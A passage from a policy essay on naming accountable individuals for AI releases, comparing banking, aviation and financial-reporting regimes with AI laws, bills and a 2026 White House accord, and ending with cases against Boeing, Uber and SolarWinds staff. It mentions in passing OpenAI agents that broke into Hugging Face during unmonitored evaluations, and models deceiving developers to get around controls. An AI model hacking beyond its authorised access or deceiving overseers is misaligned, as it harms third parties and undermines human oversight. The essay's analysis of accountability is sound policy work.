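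Some blocks belong to a company that the residents run, with volunteer directors and little money. The company has the legal duty to make the building safe but may struggle to pay for the work. Aviation's rule on resources is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch between duty and money.

### Named managers under the Online Safety Act

The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demand information from social media companies, search engines and other online services. Ofcom can also require a company that receives such a demand to name a senior manager who is in a position to make sure the company complies. If the company then commits an offence, for example by giving Ofcom false information, the named manager is guilty too if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

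The manager answers for what the company tells Ofcom, not for whether the service is safe. An executive who truthfully reports that a platform is full of dangerous material has met this responsibility. Company officers can face prosecution over some breaches of children's safety orders, but a prosecutor must show their consent, connivance or neglect.

This narrow duty would still have some value in AI. It is much easier to judge whether a company gave a regulator its real test results than whether a release was reasonable, and a named manager would have a strong reason not to let anyone leave out a bad result.

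### Chief executives' certificates under Sarbanes-Oxley

The United States passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. The act requires both the chief executive and the chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that, as far as they know, each annual and quarterly report contains no false statements about anything important. They must also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and certify that they have evaluated the ones that bring them information.

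That last part makes it harder to plead ignorance. A chief executive who never heard bad news because the company had no way of passing it on may have signed a false statement about its controls. However, the criminal penalties, up to 20 years in prison in the worst cases, apply only to officers who knew the report did not meet the requirements.

Knowledge can be hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge accounting fraud, but Scrushy said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Prosecutors could use his signature to show what he had told investors, but they still had to persuade the jury that he knew it was false.

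Accountants have detailed standards for deciding whether a company has stated its profits correctly, but no comparable standard exists for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. An honest chief executive signing a safety certificate could therefore certify only that the company ran certain tests, that the results are complete and that the safeguards it describes are in place.

### How the five systems differ

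| System | Who holds the post | Must they control resources? | Can people share the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking (UK) | Regulators list the posts; the firm chooses people, and a regulator approves them | Not a separate condition, but they should have enough authority | Sometimes, and each normally answers for the whole |
| Aviation | The company chooses, normally its chief executive | Yes | Not at the top; other managers answer for particular areas |
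| High-rise housing (England) | Whoever owns or must repair the common parts, often a company | No | Yes, but one is the principal |
| Online services (UK) | The company names a senior manager when Ofcom requires it | They must be in a position to ensure that the company complies | The company names one individual |
| Financial reports (US) | The chief executive and chief financial officer, by law | No | Both must certify the whole report |

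A law that specifies which post is accountable stops a company from choosing someone unimportant, but the person in that post may know little about the risk. A company left to choose for itself can name the person who actually runs the work, though it may also choose badly. British banking combines the two approaches, and the regulator's approval gives some protection against a poor choice.

For AI developers, aviation's condition on resources seems the most important one to copy, because launches are usually rushed to avoid losing money by waiting. It would be unfair to make someone answer for a release they lacked the resources to delay. But it would be unwise to rely on the chief executive alone, who has more to gain from the launch than almost anyone. Anthropic already makes its chief executive and its safety officer jointly responsible for approving its Risk Reports. Under a rule like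 the one for shared responsibilities in banking, each would answer for the whole decision, and neither could say that safety or money was the other's job.

### Evidence from banking

The PRA evaluated the banking regime in 2019 and 2020, using interviews, regulatory data, a survey of its own supervisors and a survey of banks and insurers, to which 120 of the 140 invited firms replied. Of the senior managers who answered, 94% thought the regime had meaningfully improved the industry's behaviour, and 83% saw a positive change in their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

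These figures are less impressive than they look, because the respondents were in effect rating their own work for a regulator with power over them. The PRA sent one part of the survey to the senior manager who oversaw the regime in each firm, and the other part to the department that carried it out. The PRA itself advises some caution because firms were answering their own regulator. Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, objects that the sample was less than 10% of the roughly 1,500 firms. This is a smaller problem, since a well-chosen sample of 120 can be informative if respondents have no reason to give favourable answers.

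A separate survey by the Banking Standards Board, an industry body, asked bank employees whether senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. This is better evidence because employees have less reason to please the regulator. However, the set of banks in the survey changed over those years, and other things besides the regime might have affected the answers. The PRA had no comparison group of similar banks outside the regime.

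The evidence that designation helps regulators do their own work is firmer. About 70% of PRA supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. When they write to a bank about a serious risk, they increasingly ask for the name of the senior manager who will deal with it. Sam Woods, who then headed the PRA, said in 2018 that it would ask "which senior manager is on the hook". Most of this supervisory work happens before any breach, and penalty counts don't include it.

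Formal action has been much rarer. Between January 2016 and the 2020 evaluation, the PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals, and 16 of those investigations were still open at the time of the evaluation. Most of the finished cases concerned breaches of the older rules. Firms must tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers, although there were around 7,850 senior management posts. The PRA called the total number of reports modest. The low number for senior managers may mean that they behaved very well or that their firms were reluctant to report them.

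Approval is also probably stricter than the PRA's record of formal rejections suggests. The PRA received 1,360 applications in the year to September 2020, and it had never formally rejected one. But firms withdrew 98 applications that year, and some of those firms probably expected a refusal.

The data on pay cuts are also hard to interpret. Between 2014 and 2018, firms reported nearly 400 serious events that led them to cut someone's variable pay. But the pay rules are older than the regime, and the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made cuts larger or more common.

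Half the firms said the regime had made the industry more risk-averse. An AI regulator might want more caution, but some firms said this was partly because they were unsure what they had to document. Managers who are unsure what counts as reasonable may spend more time protecting themselves than reducing the risk.

Most firms (83%) said the regime had not made any of these jobs harder to fill, although critics had also worried that nobody would want them. The jobs that some firms did find harder to fill included head of operations, which has very broad duties. An AI company might have similar trouble if it made one safety officer answer for everything from biological weapons to chatbots' conversations with children.

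### The 2025–26 reforms

In July 2025 the British government began to simplify the regime, with the aim of halving the burden on firms. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports on 58 responses to its proposals, most of them from financial firms and their trade bodies. Large firms complained that the annual certificates required thousands of assessments and had become a formality.

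The Treasury plans to take the certification rules out of the Act and let the regulators replace them with lighter requirements. Firms could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. Detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities would move from the Act into the regulators' own rules. These changes need new legislation, though the regulators published a first set of changes to their existing rules in April 2026.

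The core of the regime would remain, because managers whom a firm appoints by notification would have the same duties as those whom a regulator approves. A minority of respondents worried that firms would appoint unsuitable people under internal pressure, and that responsibilities would become less clear without requirements in the Act. Several firms also said that individual accountability puts off candidates for senior posts, particularly those from the United States. Most of the largest AI developers are American, so if one country alone introduced such a regime for AI, some executives might prefer to work elsewhere.

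Firms also objected to updating a manager's statement whenever the manager temporarily delegates a duty. This seems a fair complaint for most of a bank's work, but a temporary delegation can be the most important fact about an AI release. A regulator would therefore need access to the developer's own records of delegations, even if the statements were not updated.

### Why banking has no separate responsibility for AI

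In 2022 the British regulators asked whether they should add AI to the list of prescribed responsibilities, so that every bank would have a senior manager for it. *FS2/23*, the Bank of England's summary of the replies, reports that most respondents said no. Several argued that a bank uses AI in too many ways for one person to answer for all of them, or that existing responsibilities already covered it. Many wanted the people who run each part of the business to stay accountable for the AI they use. Two thought the duty would probably fall on the head of operations, whose workload was already full.

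Supporters replied that a named person would have an incentive to oversee AI properly, and that regulators would know whom to call. The regulators did not create the new responsibility. The arguments against it in the summary came from respondents, but they fit the PRA's 2020 statement that it would work with existing responsibilities wherever possible to limit the growth of new ones.

These are good arguments for a bank, which uses AI as a tool in lending, fraud detection and many other activities that each already have a senior manager. They are much weaker for a company whose main business is building AI models. Deciding whether to release a model is one of the most important things such a company does, and making one person responsible for it would be no stranger than making a bank's head of finance responsible for its accounts.

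The question came up again in *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which examined how AI might change consumer finance by 2030. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, began the review for the FCA's board in late 2025. It drew on 140 written submissions and found that no firm wanted to change the basic model of accountability. None of its seven recommendations would create a new senior management function.

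Mills distinguishes five roles a person can have when working with AI: using it as a tool, working alongside it, taking its recommendations, approving actions it has prepared, and watching while it acts within set limits. Mills concludes that the regime works well for the first three, but is harder to apply when people only approve what the AI has prepared, and harder still when they only watch. The senior manager is then still accountable, but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

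The staff on call at OpenAI on 27 June were in roughly that position, watching agents that acted on their own. A senior manager can't take reasonable steps over each action of hundreds of agents. But the manager can decide what the agents can access, what triggers an alarm and who must stop the run, and a regulator could judge the manager on those decisions. Mills similarly suggests that better testing before and after deployment could help managers show that they took reasonable steps.

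Mills also thinks that personal accountability could be valuable in a technological race, when a firm might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. Its head of operations can't treat being banned from the industry that way. This seems right in principle, although there have been so few cases so far that a ban may seem unlikely.

The review recommends that the FCA clarify what counts as reasonable steps as AI acts more independently. Most respondents to the earlier consultation also wanted practical guidance on this. In January 2026 a parliamentary committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much senior managers need to understand the AI systems they oversee, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

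In October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026). David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in late November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that they and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations. Senior managers therefore know that they will be held accountable, but they also need to know what the FCA would accept as good practice.

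The banking regime covers firms that provide financial services. A bank that uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic must therefore have a senior manager who answers for that use, but those rules do not require the developer to name anyone. Many firms told Mills they have little insight into the models they buy and little control over them. The bank's manager can test the model, limit what it does and stop using it, but only people at the developer can find out what the developer's own tests left out or delay the model's release.

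## What AI laws, accords and bills say about named individuals

AI laws require much less of developers than British banking rules require of banks. Most put duties on the company and let it choose who does the work. A few require or encourage the company to assign specific jobs to specific people, but those people rarely face a penalty for doing the job badly.

These rules can be compared by whether they require the developer to name anyone, what that person must do, and what can happen to them if they fail.

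### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the European market. An individual could be a provider, but the provider of ChatGPT's models is OpenAI, not Sam Altman. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider, but not its executives, up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

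A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there to keep its technical documents and deal with the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The representative can be a company and has no say in releases, so the appointment mainly gives the AI Office a contact in the EU.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the eighth commitment in that chapter, signatories must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk at every level of the company. The code divides the work into four responsibilities and describes one way of assigning them that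 counts as compliance.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run the activities that create the risks, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with and checking that work, including carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or products |
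| Assurance | Telling the board or a similar body whether the process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The head of research is an unusual choice to own the risk, since this person usually wants the model released. But they also control most of the work that makes a model safe or dangerous, and under the code they can't treat safety as another department's problem. The separate executive for support and monitoring is there to catch problems the head of research would prefer to overlook. The code also requires signatories to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, similar to aviation's rule on resources.

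This division of responsibility would have been useful after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because an investigator could have asked each party a different question. On a natural reading of the code, the executive in charge of the evaluations would have had to explain why they were run without OpenAI's monitoring tools, the chief risk officer why nobody had noticed the gap, and the board committee whether it had ever asked about monitoring.

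However, the code assigns responsibility for managing risk but not the authority to make decisions. The executive who monitors the risks may have no veto over a release, and the head of research may not have the final decision either. A signatory must report to the AI Office how it decided to go ahead with each model, but it could probably do so without naming the people who approved the launch. The public sees even less, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

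### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out these processes. A company could meet both requirements by writing that a committee of senior leaders reviews each model, without naming the members.

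Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, for example if it breaks its own framework or fails to report a serious incident. The law has no separate penalty for the executive who broke the framework. The fine is also small for a company that size, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the fine.

SB 53 could still make it harder for senior people to claim they didn't know about dangers. Large developers must give their safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing need not go to that person. Suppose a tester reports in March that the company has stopped monitoring some evaluations, and the directors receive the report in June and do nothing. A stockholder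 who sued them under the *Caremark* duty would have much better evidence of bad faith than if the warning had reached only the tester's manager.

California had come closer to naming someone in 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. Like a certificate under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the signature would have identified a person who had to ask questions before signing. An earlier version required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, but the legislature removed that before passing the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, mainly because it targeted large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

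Earlier versions of New York's RAISE Act had a similar provision, which required a large developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The 2026 amendments replaced most of its text with wording close to California's. They removed the requirement to designate senior personnel, leaving a more general duty to describe internal governance practices.

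The lost duty was modest, since the designated people would not have needed any power to stop a release and the Act set no personal penalty for them. But a regulator would have known whom to ask first, and a company would have found it harder to leave compliance to a committee that nobody led.

The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which must file a statement there identifying the company and its main owners. The owners' names don't help identify who approved a model, because a fund with 6% of a developer's shares, for example, has normally never seen a test result.

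### The White House accord

The leaders of six AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI, though Sam Altman is its chief executive.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the accord has four layers of control. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and that prevent the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.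 An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". It requires a team, an auditor and a committee, but not a named executive. The only individuals it names are those who signed it, and it gives them no personal duties. If Brockman left OpenAI, the commitment would remain with the company.

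The EU code is more specific than the accord about people at the level where most decisions are made. Under the accord, a company could put a junior manager who reports to the head of product in charge of its internal team. Under the arrangement in the code, an executive outside research and product development would have to do the monitoring. The accord's board committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes problems, but the accord does not explicitly give it the power to stop a release in the meantime.

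The accord also contains no penalty. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat, responded at a hearing the next day that government input is needed to keep such promises from becoming empty declarations, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

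The Federal Trade Commission might be able to enforce a promise indirectly, since it can act against companies that deceive the public. Courts have also let it pursue executives who took part in a deceptive practice or had the authority to control it. A company that advertised an independent audit it never commissioned would be an obvious target. It is doubtful that the commission would bring such a case over this accord, given how the president described it.

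The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and still release several models before the auditor reports.

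The accord will probably change some companies more than others. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six had already adopted several of these practices. Anthropic and OpenAI have board committees on safety, while the 2025 frameworks of Meta and xAI gave their boards little or no role. A committee that receives bad news directly would be a real change at Meta and xAI, because its members could no longer claim they hadn't been told.

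### Bills in Congress

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at the September hearing that the need to prove intent could limit criminal cases over hacking by AI agents. He thought existing civil law could address much of the problem, and urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for the harm even if they had been careful.

With the AI Agent Accountability Act, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, tried to deal with the problem of intent. Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, and *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) says the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law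 against hacking, and treat operators and developers differently.

An operator, who puts an agent to work, would be liable if they knew the agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both could face criminal charges and civil claims. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also pursue anyone who attempted or conspired to commit such an offence.

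The bill's test for developers is fairly easy to meet, because a developer that "should have known" may simply have been careless. When Hawley announced his plans two days earlier, he described liability for "reckless" design, which normally means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it didn't know its agents could hack, because it was testing that ability when they broke into Hugging Face. Most of the argument would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. But the bill could not make the Hugging Face breach an offence, because the Constitution bars criminal punishment for conduct that was not a crime at the time.

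Murphy said that executives should face punishment too, possibly including prison. But the bill places liability on operators and developers, and the developer of a model is normally the company. To convict its chief executive, a prosecutor would probably still have to show that the executive personally took part in the offence or conspired to commit it. Conspiracy requires an agreement, so the charge would fit two executives who agreed to launch an agent they knew was dangerous much better than an executive who never asked whether it was. The responsible corporate officer doctrine could reach the executive who never asked, but Congress would have to make clear that it applies. A provision defining which officers answer for a developer's safeguards would do more to achieve Murphy's aim than a longer maximum prison term.

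Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on 7 October. The bill covers civil claims against AI companies and does not provide a way to hold their executives to account. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes its aim as helping people harmed by AI to recover damages from developers.

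Easier claims against companies could even make it less likely that anyone finds out who made the decision. Under Ohm's strict liability, a hospital whose systems an agent had damaged would only need to prove the damage and its cause, so it would have little reason to spend years finding the manager who overrode a warning. That is good for the hospital, which mainly needs the money, but someone else would then have to investigate the manager.

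Two earlier bills use wider language. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley introduced with the Democrat Dick Durbin in 2025, would make a developer liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing its product. In the text on Congress.wiki, a "person" includes any individual as well as a company. The GUARD Act, which would restrict chatbots for children, covers "any person who owns, operates, or otherwise makes available" a chatbot, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. Such wording is common in US statutes, and it mainly ensures that the law covers developers who work alone and never set up a company. It doesn't make an executive the developer of a company's model. Nor does it make a founder with shares in OpenAI an owner of the chatbot, which belongs to the company.

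The AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to designate an agent to receive legal papers before making an AI system available in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. The US attorney general would keep a public register of these agents, and a developer that named nobody could not deploy its systems there. The rule is sensible because it would help victims who don't know where to send a lawsuit against a company in Beijing or Paris. But the agent could be a law firm that has never spoken to the developer's engineers.

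Other proposals also concentrate on companies. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft from March 2026 would impose a duty of care on those who develop and deploy AI, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous model, and would require the developer to build the means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Such an order would be more useful if the department already knew which executive could carry it out at any hour, so this bill would be a natural place to require developers to name someone.

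The Great American AI Act could remove some existing duties. Representatives Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published it as a discussion draft in June 2026. It would introduce mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and possible civil penalties, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026), in *US Federal*. But it would also override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If those laws included SB 53 and the RAISE Act, directors might lose the quarterly reports of staff concerns unless Congress added a similar duty.

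Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### China's fines on individuals

China already fines individuals as well as companies, and its rules cover some AI developers. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in 2023, a provider that breaks the rules can be penalised under the country's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a model that a company keeps for internal research.

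China's Cybersecurity Law requires a company that runs a network to put someone in charge of its security. If the company neglects its security duties and causes serious harm, regulators can fine the company and the people "directly responsible". Amendments that took effect in January 2026 raised the maximum personal fine to 1 million yuan (around $140,000) for the worst cases, such as a failure that disables the main functions of critical infrastructure.

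China's Personal Information Protection Law goes further by requiring a company that handles large amounts of personal information to appoint an officer to supervise the handling and to give the officer's name to the authorities. In serious cases, regulators can fine those directly responsible up to 1 million yuan and bar them from senior posts for a time. If a Chinese chatbot leaked millions of conversations because nobody had secured the database, the regulator would already have the officer's name and could punish whoever it later found directly responsible, whether that was the officer, an executive or an engineer.

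But these Chinese penalties concern security and data, and they do not settle who answers for the decision that a model is safe enough to release. An executive who approved a model that could help design a pathogen might have broken neither law if the company had protected its network and its users' data.

The table compares the main instruments. For the proposals, it gives what would happen if they became law.

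| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Must the developer name anyone? | What must they do? | Can they face a personal penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force; code voluntary | A representative, if the provider is outside the EU; signatories also assign four responsibilities | Deal with the AI Office; oversee, manage, monitor and check systemic risk | No, fines fall on the provider |
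| SB 53 (California) | In force | No | – | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect in January 2027 | No senior person for compliance | – | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No, only a team, an auditor and a board committee | Run and check controls, and fix problems | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Proposed | No | – | Possibly, if a prosecutor ties the person to the offence |
| CLAIM Act | Draft | No | – | It is aimed at developers |
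| AI LEAD Act | Proposed | An agent, if the developer is foreign | Receive legal papers | Not for being the agent |
| China's cybersecurity and personal information laws | In force | Yes, for network security and, at larger companies, personal information | Supervise those areas | Yes, if directly responsible for a breach |

### What a victim or regulator could find out today

Suppose a developer's agents break into a California hospital's network and patients are harmed. To find out who decided that the agents were safe to use, the hospital can start with the developer's published policies. Anthropic's policies identify two posts, but OpenAI's identify only "OpenAI Leadership".

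The incident report probably won't help the hospital either. Under SB 53, the developer must give California's Office of Emergency Services the date of a serious incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer does not have to say who approved that use, and the report is exempt from the state's public records law. The developer might not even have to report an incident like the Hugging Face breach, which injured nobody. SB 53 covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

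The hospital would therefore have to sue. If a court let the case go ahead, the hospital's lawyers could demand emails and approval records, and question employees under oath. The Raines' lawyers hope to identify OpenAI's unnamed employees this way. The process can take years, and a settlement may end the case before anything becomes public.

Regulators can find out more, and sooner. The AI Office can ask a signatory how it divided up the four responsibilities and how it decided to go ahead with a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives misleading answers. US state attorneys general can issue subpoenas, as Alabama's did to OpenAI. Congress can also call people to testify, though it doesn't always compel them to. Hawley invited Altman to the September hearing, and Altman declined. OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the Friday before.

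Even a regulator with a subpoena depends on what the company wrote down. A British bank would already have statements of responsibilities. An AI developer might have a signed approval from one executive, or only the minutes of a meeting at which nobody objected. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the accord all allow a developer to keep only the minutes, and a regulator who received them would have to interview everyone who attended.

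## When liability falls on technical and safety staff

An investigator who has only the minutes of a meeting to go on will probably start with the safety staff. They ran the tests and wrote the reports, so their names are on most of the documents. Many people would also think it fair for them to answer for a harmful release, because they understood the danger better than anyone else at the company. The argument has three premises:

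1. Research leads and safety staff know the most about what a model can do.
2. Their work helps bring about the release, because the company relies on their tests and safeguards.
3. Experts have a professional duty to protect the public from dangers that other people can't see.

These arguments all have some truth, but they mostly support a duty to warn, and many safety staff can only warn.

### What an expert who can't stop a release owes

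A safety team often knows the most, but each member may know only a part. One researcher may know that a model is good at hacking, and another that nobody is monitoring the internal tests. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage, for example, did not know what another team had known since May.

Even an employee who fully understands a danger may lack the power to act on it. Suppose a researcher finds that a model can guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and clearly tells the chief executive so. Both then know about the danger, but only the chief executive can stop the launch.

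Causal contribution depends on what the person did with the information. A tester who hides a bad result helps cause the launch, while one who reports it and is overruled has contributed to the model's existence only in the remote sense that the chip supplier has. Staff who keep working on the model after warning about it contribute a little more, although their resignation would usually only leave the company with one fewer person objecting.

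Professional duty is the weakest premise for AI, because researchers have no licence that can be revoked and no code of conduct that an outside body enforces. Engineering has such codes, but they don't require engineers to do the impossible. The US National Society of Professional Engineers tells its members to notify their employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement and endangers lives. An engineer who does so has met the duty, even if the project goes ahead.

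### Mark Forkner and the 737 MAX

Mark Forkner was Boeing's chief technical pilot while it developed the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. He dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over how much training pilots would need. He didn't design the plane or decide when to sell it.

The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. In October 2021 a grand jury charged Forkner with deceiving the FAA about it, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The FAA required only a short computer course for pilots, whereas simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

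The best-known evidence was a message Forkner sent a colleague in November 2016, after MCAS had surprised him in a simulator. He wrote that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then kept quiet about what he had learned. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* reported his defence that Boeing's engineers had not told him about changes that made the software more powerful. In March 2022 a jury took less than two hours to acquit him of all four remaining charges. Flying reported that one juror blamed a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

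The verdict means that prosecutors failed to prove their case. It doesn't establish that the engineers withheld information from Forkner, but it does show the risk of assuming that someone knew a crucial fact because their job title suggests they should have.

No other Boeing employee faced criminal charges, although the company had agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in which the Department of Justice accepted that senior management had not facilitated the deception. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, lost his job in December 2019 but left with around $62 million in pension benefits and stock. In 2022 he paid $1 million to settle a civil claim that he had misled investors after the crashes about the plane's safety. He neither admitted nor denied the claim.

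### Joe Sullivan and Uber

Joe Sullivan had much more influence at Uber than Forkner had at Boeing. He was a former federal prosecutor who became Uber's chief security officer in 2015 and also its deputy general counsel in 2016. Judge McKeown (2025) recounts in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* that Sullivan testified to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about how Uber protected its data when the agency was investigating the company over a 2014 data breach.

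In October 2016, hackers got into Uber's data in much the same way as before and took the names and licence numbers of around 600,000 people. Sullivan and his staff tracked them down. Uber paid them $100,000, and the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that described the hack as security research. Sullivan then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted, although the hackers had found some that was not. He told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive, that the hackers had signed the agreement, but he didn't tell the general counsel. When Dara Khosrowshahi replaced Kalanick in 2017, Sullivan falsely told him that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach.

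In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to The Record's *Ex-Uber CSO given three-year probation sentence, avoids prison after guilty verdict*. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction in 2025. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

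Prosecutors never charged Kalanick, whom investors had forced out months before the breach became public. Orrick called him "at least as culpable as Mr. Sullivan" and asked why he had faced no charges, but the prosecutor declined to answer. An Uber lawyer who knew about the breach lost his job and testified under immunity. Uber accepted responsibility for hiding the attack and helped prosecutors with the case against Sullivan, according to ASIS International, a professional body for security staff.

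### Timothy Brown and SolarWinds

Timothy Brown ran security architecture at SolarWinds, a Texas software company, when Russian hackers hid malicious code in one of its updates in 2020. More than 16,000 customers downloaded the update, including at least nine US federal agencies. Brown later became the company's chief information security officer.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, sued the company and Brown in October 2023. The SEC (2023) alleged that they had misled investors by overstating how good the company's security was. Its evidence included Brown's own warnings to colleagues, such as a 2018 presentation that described the company's critical assets as "in a very vulnerable state". The SEC also alleged that he had failed to fix the problems or, at times, to raise them far enough within the company.

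The SolarWinds case was the SEC's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum and Rudawski, 2025). In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of it, leaving claims about what the company's website said about passwords and access controls. The SEC later acknowledged that SolarWinds had followed many of the practices the website described, and in November 2025 it dropped the case for good. According to the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), it did so "in the exercise of its discretion" and did not commit to treating other cases the same way, so security chiefs can't rely on the outcome as a precedent.

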